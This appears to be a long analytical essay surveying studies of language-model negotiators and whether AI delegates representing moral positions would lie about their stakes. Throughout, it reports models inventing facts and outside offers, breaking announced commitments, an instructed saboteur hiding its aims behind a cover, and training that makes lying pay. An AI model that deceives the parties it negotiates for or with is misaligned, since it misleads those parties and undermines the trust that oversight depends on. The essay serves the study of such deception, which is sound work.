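In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) adapted exercises from business-school courses for 13 language models. Every model negotiated against every other in three scenarios: a job offer, a licence for an invention, and the price of a contractor's work. Each side had its own private values for a deal and for no deal, and the two exchanged messages for up to six rounds.

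GPT-5 then read the transcripts together with both sides' private instructions and listed the lies. It looked for invented facts, such as a boss who had supposedly refused a request, and for false claims about the rules or about the speaker's own limits and no-deal value. The table gives lies per 100 messages for some of the models.

| Model | Negotiations over several issues | Negotiations over price alone |
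|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48 | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23 | 50 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 29 |
| Grok 4 | 7 | 21 |
| o4-mini (high effort) | 6 | 47 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 3 | 12 |

Most of these models lied more when they negotiated only over price than when there were several issues. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a negotiator with a single number to discuss has to argue from costs, deadlines and rival quotes, which the other side can't verify. If that is right, moral negotiation may encourage a lot of lying, because claims about moral stakes are even harder to verify. But Gemini 3 Pro lied twice as often when there were several issues, so the explanation doesn't fit every model.

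In 3,270 deals over several issues, Zhu and colleagues found that negotiators who lied more than their partners tended to get a larger share of the "pie", the total gain over both no-deal values. Each extra lie per message, relative to the other side, was associated with 3.23 percentage points more of the pie. Few negotiators had a gap that large. A gap of one standard deviation, or 0.575 lies per message, was associated with 1.86 percentage points more. In the hospital example, where two honest agents share a total gain of 90, that would be worth about 1.7 points to the liar. By comparison, Rights gained 8 points from its false ranking under Nash's rule.

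The analysis adjusts for which models were negotiating, so the result isn't just due to skilled models lying more. It still doesn't prove that lying caused the gain, because a negotiator that holds out for better terms has to give more reasons for them, and some of those reasons may be false. The analysis also excludes failed talks, so it can't be used to detect lies that prevented a deal.

Another judge model rated how suitable each negotiator would be for repeat business. The side with the better rating tended to get the smaller share, by about 1.8 percentage points for each standard deviation. Each negotiation stood alone, so the results would not show any later harm to a negotiator that won by behaving badly.

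PieArena's lie rates probably miss much of the exaggeration that matters in moral bargaining, because the judge is instructed not to count opinions, preferences or vague statements as lies. If Welfare called consent rules "extremely important to us", the judge would not count that as a lie, but it might count Welfare giving its stake as 55 when the figure in its instructions was 30. The rates are therefore better evidence about invented constraints and no-deal values than about misreported priorities.

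*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports how often negotiators in simulated house sales invented an outside offer, which is a lie about a no-deal value. The seller would accept $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. Four small OpenAI models each played both sides of 100 sales, and the researchers compared them with people who had negotiated the same sale. o4-mini invented an alternative to the deal 7% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 5%, compared with 3% for people. The differences are small, and a language model did the labelling. The models invented alternatives more often when the researchers left out the details of the house and its neighbourhood, perhaps because the models then had fewer true things to argue from.

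Honesty about stakes helps only if the agents can find the trades it makes possible, and earlier models were poor at this. In PieArena, two copies of GPT-5 negotiating a job offer captured 96% of the largest possible joint gain when they reached a deal. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did almost as well, while 23 pairs of business students averaged 87%. Claude Opus 4.5 captured only 80%, but 90% when Zhu and colleagues prompted it to track the other side's priorities and plan each round. So the weak trading that Cosentino and colleagues saw in their car sales is not a fixed limit of language models.

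### Announcements that models do not keep

When Rights says that it will never sign without public reporting, it is announcing its own future conduct. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do what they announce. Each group of five agents played one of six games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent privately wrote down what it intended to do and what it would announce. It then made its announcement, saw everyone else's, and chose an action. Making an announcement carried no penalty, and agents did not have to do what they had announced.

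When all the agents in a group ran on the same model, how often they broke their word depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 agents did so 97% of the time in the Diner's Dilemma, where five people split a restaurant bill equally and each is tempted to order the expensive meal, but only 15% of the time in a game where everyone's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort. Claude Opus 4.6 agents never broke their word in the effort game, but did so 62% of the time in a game where somebody has to volunteer to take a loss for the group. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10% to 99%. The low rates in the effort game fit the theory of cheap talk, since players who want the same thing have little reason to mislead one another.

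In the conditions with the most broken announcements, agents had planned over 90% of the breaches in private. For example, an agent would write that it was going to announce the cheap meal and order the expensive one, and then do so. But GPT-5.2 had planned fewer than 5% of its breaches in the volunteering game.

The private plans are weaker evidence of intent than they look, because the model writes them on request and they may not reflect what determines its choice. The model also had to state its intended action and its planned announcement separately, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

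A broken announcement does not always exploit anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents broke 98% of their announcements by saying that they would order the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. They earned an average of 2.99 points each, while the GPT-5.2 agents all ordered the expensive meal and earned 2.00. The two groups appear almost equally deceptive if we only count broken announcements, even though the Llama agents' choices benefited one another.

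Every agent knew everyone's payoffs, so this experiment had no private stakes to misreport. It is more relevant to feigned commitment, where an agent lies about what it will do, than to exaggeration. *The Structure of Deception*, a master's thesis (Shi, 2026), also describes a looser simulation in which agents gathered resources and talked freely. Premeditated deception in that simulation was strategic silence, which a classifier that checks messages one at a time can't observe. A negotiator that hides its priorities by not mentioning them would go undetected by the same kind of check.

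Mixing models also caused problems because some treated announcements as binding and others treated them as non-binding. Shi and colleagues report that this produced payoff gaps of up to 5 points that lasted through all ten rounds, and that speaking last did not protect the model in the minority. In the hospital example, if Welfare's model took "never" literally and Rights' model used it as an opening bid, Rights could win their game of Chicken every time, even if neither operator intended this.

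Some agents became more honest with experience. Claude broke all of its announcements in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma and only 6% in the second, though the rate then settled between 12% and 28%. GPT-5.2 became less honest in the volunteering game, breaking 10% of its announcements in the first round and more than a third by the fifth.

Dishonesty might also spread between agents. If delegates copied an exaggeration they had seen succeed, one dishonest delegate could corrupt a large moral parliament.

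### What counts as a bluff by a model

A false claim in a transcript may come from the model's lack of ability, its own tendency to make such claims, or its instructions. These causes call for different remedies, but a lie rate doesn't distinguish between them.

A model's lack of ability can be mistaken for honesty or deceit. Several of Shah and colleagues' sellers revealed the lowest price they would accept, against their instructions. They were candid only because they were bad at keeping a secret, and a better model with the same instructions might reveal much less. In PieArena, GPT-4.1 correctly calculated the value of its own final deal only 5% of the time, so if it told a partner that a deal was worth little to it, the claim could easily be a mistake. Hoshino and colleagues likewise found that models misreported their preferences under a complicated matching rule and often got worse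 places as a result.

Before choosing their models, Zhu and colleagues tested 232 candidates on a land sale that should always fail. The seller would not sell at any price unless the current use of the site continued, and the buyer would accept no limits on how it used the site. Each model played both sides six times, and 83 failed to walk away at least once. If such a model called a prohibition absolute and then traded it away, it may have lost track of a real commitment in its instructions, though an observer might conclude that it had been bluffing.

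Instructions can change how often a model lies even when they don't mention lying. Prompts that asked for tactics, opening anchors and persuasive framing helped Claude Opus 4.5 find better trades and reduced its lies from 27 to 19 per 100 messages, but the same prompts increased GPT-4.1's lies from 33 to 46. The two models evidently differed in what they treated as allowed under those prompts.

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues varied whether agents had explicit permission to lie. The agents managed industrial, military and ecological resources, and could announce future attacks on their neighbours. Some deceived others even without permission. Granting permission mainly increased bluffing and diversion, and had less effect on direct betrayal. However, withholding permission to lie is different from ordering an agent to be honest. A model that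 infers from a competitive game that bluffing is normal may behave differently if its operator forbids bluffing.

To separate a model's tendency to bluff from its ability to do so, researchers would first have to show that it can bluff successfully when told to. They could then give it the same stakes with neutral instructions, and again with an instruction to be honest. A model that bluffs well only on request is inclined to be honest, at least in that setting. Researchers would learn little about the inclinations of a model that bluffs badly even when told to.

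The judges are also fallible. Zhu and colleagues had eight language models look for lies in the same PieArena transcripts. The models' agreement was 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people also marked lies in 96 of the transcripts. Zhu and colleagues chose GPT-5 as the judge because its counts had a correlation of 0.755 with the average human count, but three of the other models had correlations below 0.25. The two people's counts had a correlation of only 0.64 with each other, so part of the problem is that lies in negotiation are hard to define.

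Judges also scored models from their own family differently. GPT judges found about 6 more lies per 100 messages in GPT models than expected from the other judges' counts, while the Grok judge found about 8 fewer in Grok models. These biases barely changed the ranking of the 13 models, and favouritism can't explain Grok's low lie rates because GPT-5 counted the lies. But a difference of a few lies per 100 messages between two models may not mean much.

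### Recognising an obstructive negotiator

A reputation for dishonesty deters an agent only if others notice its conduct and respond to it. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested both conditions in a series of 20 negotiations among the same five parties. Each negotiation covered five issues in a new project, such as its budget, location and compensation. A deal needed four of the five votes.

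One of the five agents had secret orders to obstruct every deal while keeping its public explanations consistent with its cover. In the terms of the hospital example, it concealed a no-deal value higher than any deal could offer, and presented its refusals as hard but honest bargaining. Even without the saboteur's vote, the other four could always have passed a deal that was good for all of them. After each negotiation, the agents scored how far they trusted one another, and only these scores carried over to the next negotiation.

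Sarker and colleagues focused on two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, and compared several ways of scoring trust. In their main setting, honest agents ranked the saboteur least trustworthy in at least 82.5% of their assessments by the fifth negotiation. Yet the scores alone did not significantly increase agreement. Some agents took the saboteur's rejection to mean the deal was already lost and voted against it too. Others trusted the proposer but held out for a better offer.

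Agreement rose when the agents also received advice on how to use the scores. The next table shows the results for Grok in groups with a saboteur, one hard bargainer and three parties that were more accommodating.

| What the honest agents received | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% |
| Trust scores only | 35.5–45% |
| Trust scores and advice | 58–68.5% |
| Advice, with every score fixed at the midpoint | 49% |

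Advice alone did little, so the agents needed to know whom to distrust as well as how to respond. Gemini generally identified the saboteur at least as well as Grok, but benefited less. In the main setting, with two hard bargainers, neither the scores nor the advice significantly changed how often Gemini reached a deal.

One scoring method gave agents a fixed list of behaviours to look for, such as casting a decisive vote against a deal. When Gemini used it, most of the proposals that met with low trust came from honest hard bargainers, not from the saboteur. A delegate with a sincere, absolute moral prohibition would also vote against many deals, so a system that scores obstruction could easily mistake it for a saboteur.

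The experiment doesn't show how often models obstruct without being told to, because the saboteur was instructed to do so. The saboteur also aimed to prevent any deal, whereas a strategic exaggerator aims for a better one. That should make the exaggerator harder to detect, since it votes for most of the deals that others would accept.

### When moral framing and payoffs conflict

Models may behave better when they recognise that a decision is a moral one. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models in MoralSim, a set of repeated two-player games in which the ethical choice earns less. In one setting, two business partners have signed a contract to report their monthly earnings truthfully and pool them, but either can keep more by underreporting. The other settings concern users' privacy and a cleaner way to make household products.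 The researchers compared the models' choices in these settings with their choices in the same games described in neutral terms.

The table shows the average results for six of the models. Cooperation means taking the ethical option, or contributing a larger share where the choice is a matter of degree. Payoffs are scaled from 0 to 100, where 0 is the least an agent could have earned given what the other player did and 100 is the most.

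| Model | Cooperation, neutral | Cooperation, moral | Payoff, neutral | Payoff, moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 76% | 68 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% | 80 | 32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% | 66 | 43 |
| o3-mini | 20% | 47% | 80 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% | 100 | 84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 8% | 100 | 92 |

Moral framing made every model cooperate more and earn less money. The size of the effect varied greatly between models, and none chose the ethical option consistently. These models are now old, so their individual figures matter less than how widely they differed. A hospital relying on an agent to act ethically would need to test the particular model it planned to use.

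MoralSim comes closer to moral misreporting than the business studies do, because one of its three moral settings is about truthful reporting. But the published averages combine all three settings. The agents also could not talk to each other, and they played against programmed opponents that either always cooperated or always defected.

MoralSim sets ethics against profit, and its agents had no explicit goal. For an agent that represents an ethical position, however, a successful lie brings about a result that the agent's position favors. If Rights lied, it would be to protect animals or patients, not to earn more from household cleaner. The moral language that made the models in MoralSim more cooperative might therefore make a committed advocate more willing to mislead. It might also remind the advocate that deception is wrong, and MoralSim's results don't show which effect would be stronger.

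### What training rewards

An operator can also train an agent to negotiate, and the reward determines whether exaggeration helps the agent. In Anantaprayoon and colleagues' training method, copies of a language model argue over dilemmas such as who should get the last ventilator, and the joint result gets a single score.

The researchers first had Gemini 3 Pro write 1,100 dilemmas. About 30% involve high professional stakes, 40% personal relationships and 30% everyday matters, such as what to do about a colleague who takes credit for shared ideas. Training then repeats these steps:

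1. The program picks a dilemma and one of the 25 pairs of opposing personas. It gives one persona to the model in training, Qwen3-14B, and the other to a frozen copy of the same model.
2. The two discuss the dilemma for up to seven turns. Their instructions are to stay true to their own personas, take account of the other's aims, and promote "collective agency", an ideal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality.
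3. After each turn, GPT-4o-mini judges whether they have agreed on a concrete plan. If they have, the model in training writes up the result.
4. GPT-4o-mini scores the write-up from 0 to 5 for collective agency. If there was no agreement, the score is 0.
5. The program runs eight such conversations on the same dilemma and compares each score with the group's average. It then makes the model more likely to talk as it did in the better conversations and less likely to talk as it did in the worse ones.

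If seven of the eight conversations score 4 and the other ends without agreement, scoring 0, the average is 3.5. Each success is then 0.5 above the average and the failure is 3.5 below it, so the failure counts seven times as heavily as each success, in the opposite direction.

During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. GPT-5.2 then compared the trained model's solutions with the original model's. Among comparisons with a consistent verdict, it rated the trained model's handling of the conflict better in 63% when both models sampled their answers at random, and in 57% when they always chose the most likely next word. The 57% figure varied by about 10 percentage points between runs, so it is weak evidence of improvement.

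A version of the model trained for collective agency without negotiation did worse than the original at resolving conflicts, winning about 40% of comparisons. The negotiating version beat it about 70% of the time. Performance on general tests of instruction-following, mathematics and science stayed roughly the same.

### Why a shared score discourages exaggeration

Suppose the hospital in the example uses Nash's rule and trains each agent on its own points rather than on a shared score. Rights tries the negotiation eight times. In seven it reports honestly and gets 65 points, and in one it happens to report stakes of 55, 35 and 10 and gets 73. Training then makes the false report more likely, although nobody has told Rights to lie. The models of Lewis and colleagues, which learned to feign interest in worthless items, were also rewarded for their own points.

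Suppose both agents receive the sum of their points instead. The honest deal earns 130. Rights' lie gives it a small chance of stopping the animal trials, which would gain Rights 30 points but lose Welfare 60. The sum falls to about 127 on average, so training discourages the lie. A lie that only wins Rights public reporting leaves the sum at 130, because both agents value that issue at 10, so training would neither encourage nor discourage it.

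Partial sharing, where each agent receives its own points plus a fraction of the other's, may not be enough to deter lying. Rights gains about 8 points from the larger lie and Welfare loses about 11, so the fraction would have to be nearly three-quarters before Rights stopped benefiting. Rights gains 5 points from the lie about public reporting and Welfare loses 5, so Rights would benefit from that lie unless the fraction were 100%.

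Adding up points requires a common unit, which two moral theories may not have. Anantaprayoon and colleagues avoid this problem because their score doesn't depend on the parties' stakes. A persona gains no private reward by exaggerating, although an exaggeration could still help if it led to a plan the judge liked better.

The same feature may make the agents poor representatives. Suppose the hospital trained Welfare and Rights this way, and the judge favored plans that ban animal trials. If Welfare conceded all three issues in its first message, both agents would earn a high score, even though the result is worth 0 by Welfare's own standards, less than the 20 it would get by walking away. Training might even teach Welfare to understate its stakes by saying that animal trials hardly matter to it, because this brings agreement sooner.

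Giving a reward of zero for every failed negotiation adds to the pressure. Some negotiations, like the land sale Zhu and colleagues used to test their models, ought to fail. An agent whose position contains an absolute prohibition should refuse any deal that violates it, but this reward would gradually train it to accept such deals.

One published example shows how hard it is to tell a good synthesis from one side giving in. A therapist's client confesses to an old crime for which somebody else is in prison. One persona defends confidentiality and the other wants justice for the prisoner. The trained model proposes guiding the client towards a voluntary confession, and GPT-5.2 praised this as a realistic way to respect both values. But if the client refuses, the plan protects confidentiality and leaves the innocent person in prison, so an advocate for justice would surely have asked for more.

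Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how well the solutions satisfied both personas, and that faster agreement may mean premature compromise. They also did not separate the effect of negotiating from the effect of practising on dilemmas. To check for faithfulness, they could give each persona written stakes before the conversation and calculate what the final plan is worth to each. A reward could then subtract points whenever a plan leaves a persona worse off than no deal. If the agents reported their own no-deal values, they would again have some incentive to lie, so the trainer would have to set those values.

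### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have given language models ethical positions with private stakes and then measured how often the models misreport those stakes. Ecoffet and Lehman's agents represented moral theories and learned to exaggerate, but only through their votes. Anantaprayoon and colleagues' personas discuss moral dilemmas in words but have no fixed stakes to misreport. The negotiators in PieArena have fixed stakes, but they bargain over salaries, licences and prices rather than ethical positions.

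In a first version of the test, researchers could show each of two models only its own column of the table of stakes from the hospital example, then compare every claim about priorities with the true figures. They would also want to compare what an agent says with the deals it is willing to sign. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes a bargaining environment that would make this easier, because it keeps binding offers separate from ordinary messages.

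A second group of models could negotiate with the same numbers under different labels, with animal trials renamed salary and consent rules renamed holiday. The business studies would be a reasonable guide to moral negotiation if the models misreported both sets of stakes equally often, but misleading if they lied more or less often about animals than about salaries.

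## Whether positions that forbid lying lose influence

Suppose Rights speaks for a theory that forbids lying, and Welfare speaks for one that allows any lie that does enough good. The hospital gives the two theories equal weight and uses Nash's rule. If Rights reports its stakes honestly and Welfare lies well, Welfare gets about 73 points and Rights about 54. Each would have got 65 if both had been honest.

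Welfare could also get 73 points without lying, but only if the hospital's credence in total welfare rose from 50% to about 76%. This assumes the version of Nash's rule that weights theories by credence, with both no-deal values still at 20. A lie can therefore gain a theory as many points as strong evidence that it is true.

The general argument runs as follows:

1. Some ethical positions forbid deception, and others permit it when the result is good enough.
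2. A faithful representative follows its own position's rules while it negotiates.
3. Misstating stakes sometimes gets a negotiator a better deal.
4. Positions that permit deception therefore gain influence for a reason unrelated to their merit or to anyone's credence in them.

This would be a serious flaw in a moral parliament, where influence is meant to depend on credence. But all three premises are open to doubt.

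### How much a ban on lying rules out

*Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a study of moral consistency in language models, draws the usual contrast between deontologists, who consider lying wrong in itself, and utilitarians, who would lie if telling the truth would cause harm.

In a negotiation the contrast is less sharp, because a ban on lying may still permit silence and misleading truths. Language models seem to rely on these more than on outright lies. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed 1,100 games of Among Us, in which impostors hide among a crew. The models deceived mostly by equivocating, which rarely helped them win.

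In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) found something similar when models haggled over cheap groceries. In some negotiations, one side knew both sides' price limits and the other knew only its own. A judge model rated the informed side's honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 was an outright lie, 1 was misleading but technically true, and 2 was withholding information. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. A representative whose theory banned only false statements could still use most of these tactics.

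An honest agent can sometimes get what a bluffer gets. If Rights' operator really forbids it to sign without public reporting, Rights can truthfully refuse and get the same 70 points as from a successful bluff. But it runs a greater risk because it can't back down as a bluffer could.

A consequentialist may also refuse to lie, because lies destroy trust. Suppose Rights punishes a detected lie with coin tosses, as in the repeated points game. If one more negotiation remains, a lie that gains Welfare 8 points isn't worth telling when the chance of detection is above about 55%. If ten more remain, even a 6% chance is enough to deter it. But this reason for honesty depends on there being later negotiations. In the last one, Welfare has a reason to lie again, while Rights's theory still forbids lying.

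### Whether a representative may bluff

In a 1968 *Harvard Business Review* article, Albert Carr claimed that most business bluffing is game strategy, like bluffing in poker, and "does not reflect on the morality of the bluffer" (quoted in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*). If Carr is right, a theory that forbids lying could let its representative bluff as freely as the representatives of other theories.

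Kirkpatrick (2002), in *A Critique of "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*, identifies the comparison with poker as the core of Carr's case. The comparison is also the weak point of that case. Poker players have joined a game in which all of them may bluff, whereas a delegate whose theory counts bluffs as lies may not bluff even though the others may. A bluff also doesn't become harmless because people expect bluffing in general. A player who folds a good hand in response to a bluff knows that bluffs happen, but is still misled about this one. Carr's defence works best for negotiators who have accepted the same rules, and moral theories disagree about what the rules should be.

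University notes on the article, *Albert Carr “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”*, say it also claims that people who refuse such practices put themselves at a serious disadvantage. The notes add that surviving in business is very different from succeeding in it. In the hospital case, an honest Rights loses 11 points when it faces a liar, but it still gets 54, far more than the 20 it would get from no deal.

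A representative's duties may also differ from those of the position it represents. A lawyer may not lie to a court even if the client would, and the hospital could hold both agents to the same standard of honesty whatever their theories permit. Conversely, a representative may be allowed to bluff even if its theory forbids lying. When Kira imagines a parliament in her head, her delegates' bluffs deceive nobody, so a theory that forbids *her* to lie doesn't obviously forbid them. But AI agents that negotiate for different people make real statements to others, and a ban on lying would naturally cover those statements.

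### Whether deception pays

The models that haggled over groceries gained nothing by misleading each other. The side with less information got the better price. When a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller knew the buyer's limit and the buyer didn't know the seller's, the seller got only 29% of the available gain. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that uninformed agents usually opened with demands beyond the other side's true limit, while informed agents opened more softly and conceded more.

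This changed when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its own profit. The model got better prices, and its honesty rating fell by 0.35 points as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller. Honesty was not part of the reward. In one test, the trained buyer's price advantage almost disappeared without written messages, so the advantage depended on what the buyer wrote, though not necessarily on lies. The argument that positions lose influence by forbidding lies is therefore weak for the off-the-shelf models in this study and stronger for agents whose operators train them to win.

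### When honesty is an asset

The conclusion may not follow even if all the premises are true, because other negotiators can believe an agent that is known not to lie. Suppose Welfare and Rights ignore each other's claims and toss coins, which gives each of them 50. If Welfare learns that Rights never lies, Rights can credibly say that consent matters more to it than trials. Welfare already knows its own stakes, so only Rights needs to be credible for Welfare to propose the usual trade, which is worth 65 to each. Rights doesn't have to reveal how little it would accept, since a ban on lying lets it decline to answer.

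A reputation for honesty also protects a real commitment, but only if others can distinguish the honest agent from an imitator. Suppose some agents that call public reporting non-negotiable mean it, others are bluffing, and Welfare can't tell them apart. As before, Welfare should stand firm only if it is more than eight-ninths sure the agent is bluffing.

If more than one in nine of these agents are sincere, Welfare gives way to all of them, and the bluffers do as well as the honest agents. If fewer are sincere, Welfare stands firm against all of them. The bluffers then back down and get 65, while the honest agents get no deal. So if Welfare can't tell the two apart, honest agents never do better than bluffers and sometimes do much worse. If Welfare could identify the honest agents, it would give way to them and challenge everyone else. Honest agents would then get 70 and bluffers 65.

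A negotiator's words alone don't show whether it is telling the truth. In one negotiation in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a study of simulated markets, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 35 truthfully rejected an offer of 32 as below its cost. In another, a seller running on the same model said that 25 was below its cost, which was actually 22.4. The buyer, a GPT-5.1 agent, concluded that the cost was probably "somewhat above 25". The study doesn't claim that the seller meant to deceive, but the buyer had no way to tell the false statement from a true one.

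A record of past conduct is more useful. In Bhandary and colleagues' resource game, groups preserved 54% of their shared environment when agents could see how truthful their neighbours had been, and 40% when they couldn't. These are averages for whole groups, so they don't show whether truthful agents did better than liars.

### Agents that lie only when the harm is small enough

Many people will lie for gain, but not at every opportunity. In one well-known type of experiment, people roll a die in private and earn more for reporting a higher number. *Mechanism Design with Moral Bidders* (Dobzinski and Oren, 2021) cites an analysis in which participants collected only about 25% of what they could have gained by lying. Other experiments found that people lie less when their gain is small compared with the other person's loss.

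Dobzinski and Oren build auctions for bidders like this. Their bidders lie only if the gain exceeds α times the harm to the others, where α is a number between 0 and 1. A rule is "α-moral" if every profitable lie satisfies

gain to the liar ≤ α × total loss to the others

If α is 0, no lie can benefit the liar, so the rule is strategy-proof. A higher α lets the designer use rules that would otherwise encourage lying.

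Suppose the hospital has only animal trials to settle, worth 60 to Welfare and 30 to Rights. It sides with whoever reports the larger stake and charges nothing. Ordinary agents would both report enormous numbers. But if Rights won by reporting 61, it would gain 30 and Welfare would lose 60, so Rights stays honest if its α is at least 0.5. If α is 1, the rule works for any pair of stakes, because the loser never has more to gain than the winner has to lose. The hospital then doesn't need payments, which are a poor fit for many ethical positions.

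With a lower α, the hospital may need to charge something. If trials were worth 50 to Rights and α were 0.5, the winner would have to pay four-sevenths of the other side's reported stake, so Welfare would pay about 29 instead of the 50 a strategy-proof auction would charge. The closer the two stakes are, the closer the charge must be to the full amount.

The model fits moral negotiation imperfectly. It requires a common unit for comparing one side's gain with the other's loss. It also requires each agent to count the other's losses as bad, and an advocate of total welfare may see nothing bad in a defeat for animal rights. Dobzinski and Oren say their model is usually irrelevant to competing firms and better suited to colleagues, such as laboratory heads who all want the same microscope.

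A designer also has to plan for the least scrupulous agent. If Rights had an α of 1 and Welfare an α of 0, the rule without payments would let Welfare win every issue by exaggerating. Relying on the agents' restraint would then put the honest position at an even greater disadvantage.

### Asking what would happen if everyone lied

Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries*, models a different kind of restraint, based on Kant's idea that you should act only on principles you could want everyone to follow. Two agents choose how they would behave as buyer and as seller before they learn which role they will have. Each then maximises

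(1 − κ) × its actual result + κ × its result if the other agent used the same strategy

Here κ is the agent's degree of morality, from 0 to 1. The table applies this test and Dobzinski and Oren's test to three lies that Rights could tell under Nash's rule.

| Rights' lie | Rights gains | Welfare loses | Result for each if both lie this way | α needed to deter it | κ needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
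| Reports stakes of 55, 35, 10 | 8 | 11 | 35 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Feigns commitment on public reporting | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Reports stakes of 44, 46, 10 | 5 | 5 | 65 | 1 | none below 1 |

Even a modest κ deters the first two lies, because they would be disastrous if both agents told them, but it doesn't deter the mild exaggeration in the last row. If both agents exaggerated that way, they would still reach the honest deal, so an agent can approve of the lie as a general practice and gain from being the only one to tell it.

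Rivero-Wildemauwe's own results concern sales in which one side has private information. If the seller doesn't know what an item is worth to the buyer, selfish agents may settle on a price that shuts out buyers who value it less, even though selling to them would benefit both sides. Any κ strictly between 0 and 1 rules out such outcomes, but altruism, meaning direct concern for the other side's payoff, doesn't reliably do so. The result is weaker than it sounds because it depends on agents adjusting their terms for a moral gain when doing so barely reduces their own payoff.

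Honesty requires more morality when some sales do harm. Suppose a good item is worth 60 to its seller and 100 to a buyer, a bad item is worth 40 to its seller and 20 to a buyer, and only the seller can tell them apart. At a price of 60, the owner of a bad item gains 20 by passing it off as good, but the sale reduces total value by 20. The owner resists only if κ is at least 0.5.

But an agent with a κ of 1 can miss good deals, because it ignores what its partner is doing. It might ask a price that it would pay itself and never notice that the buyer has set a lower limit. Only one side in the model has a secret, so the model doesn't overturn the result that Erika and Peter must miss some beneficial piano sales. A committed advocate also may not care how it would do if it represented a theory it rejects.

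### Forbidding deceit by stipulation

The designer of a moral parliament could declare that delegates don't lie or make threats. In *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, one participant argues for limiting persuasion more generally, including pleading, framing and unreliable claims, so that more of the moral reasoning stays within the theories.

If no delegate in Newberry and Ord's thought experiment could lie, utilitarian delegates would keep all their votes, but theories that permit lying would lose their advantage over those that forbid it. The delegates would no longer follow their own theories in every respect, but that seems a minor drawback.

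Someone has to enforce the rule on AI agents, and it isn't clear what the rule would be for threats. Rights must be free to say that it will reject a bad deal, which resembles a threat to walk away.

Lies are easier to define, but a ban on them is still hard to enforce. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had a second judge model, GLM 5.2, re-rate their negotiations. The two judges ranked the experiments by average honesty almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98, but they differed on what counted as a lie and what counted as a misleading truth. This level of agreement may be enough to compare agents, but not to punish one for a particular sentence.

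Training can also discourage lying. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite a bargaining model from 2022 whose developers combined a falsehood detector with a reward that penalised lies. A hospital could do the same only if it knew each position's true stakes.

Taking away the agents' ability to talk is also not enough, because they can still bargain aggressively through their offers. In one test without messages, a seller trained for profit still pushed for high prices, but its rate of completed deals fell from 63% to 2.5%.

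Weak enforcement could bring the original problem back. If the hospital forbids deceit but seldom catches it, a delegate whose theory prohibits lying will still obey, while one whose theory judges acts by their results will obey only when that does more good than lying. The second delegate may think that an undetected lie about animal trials would save many patients.
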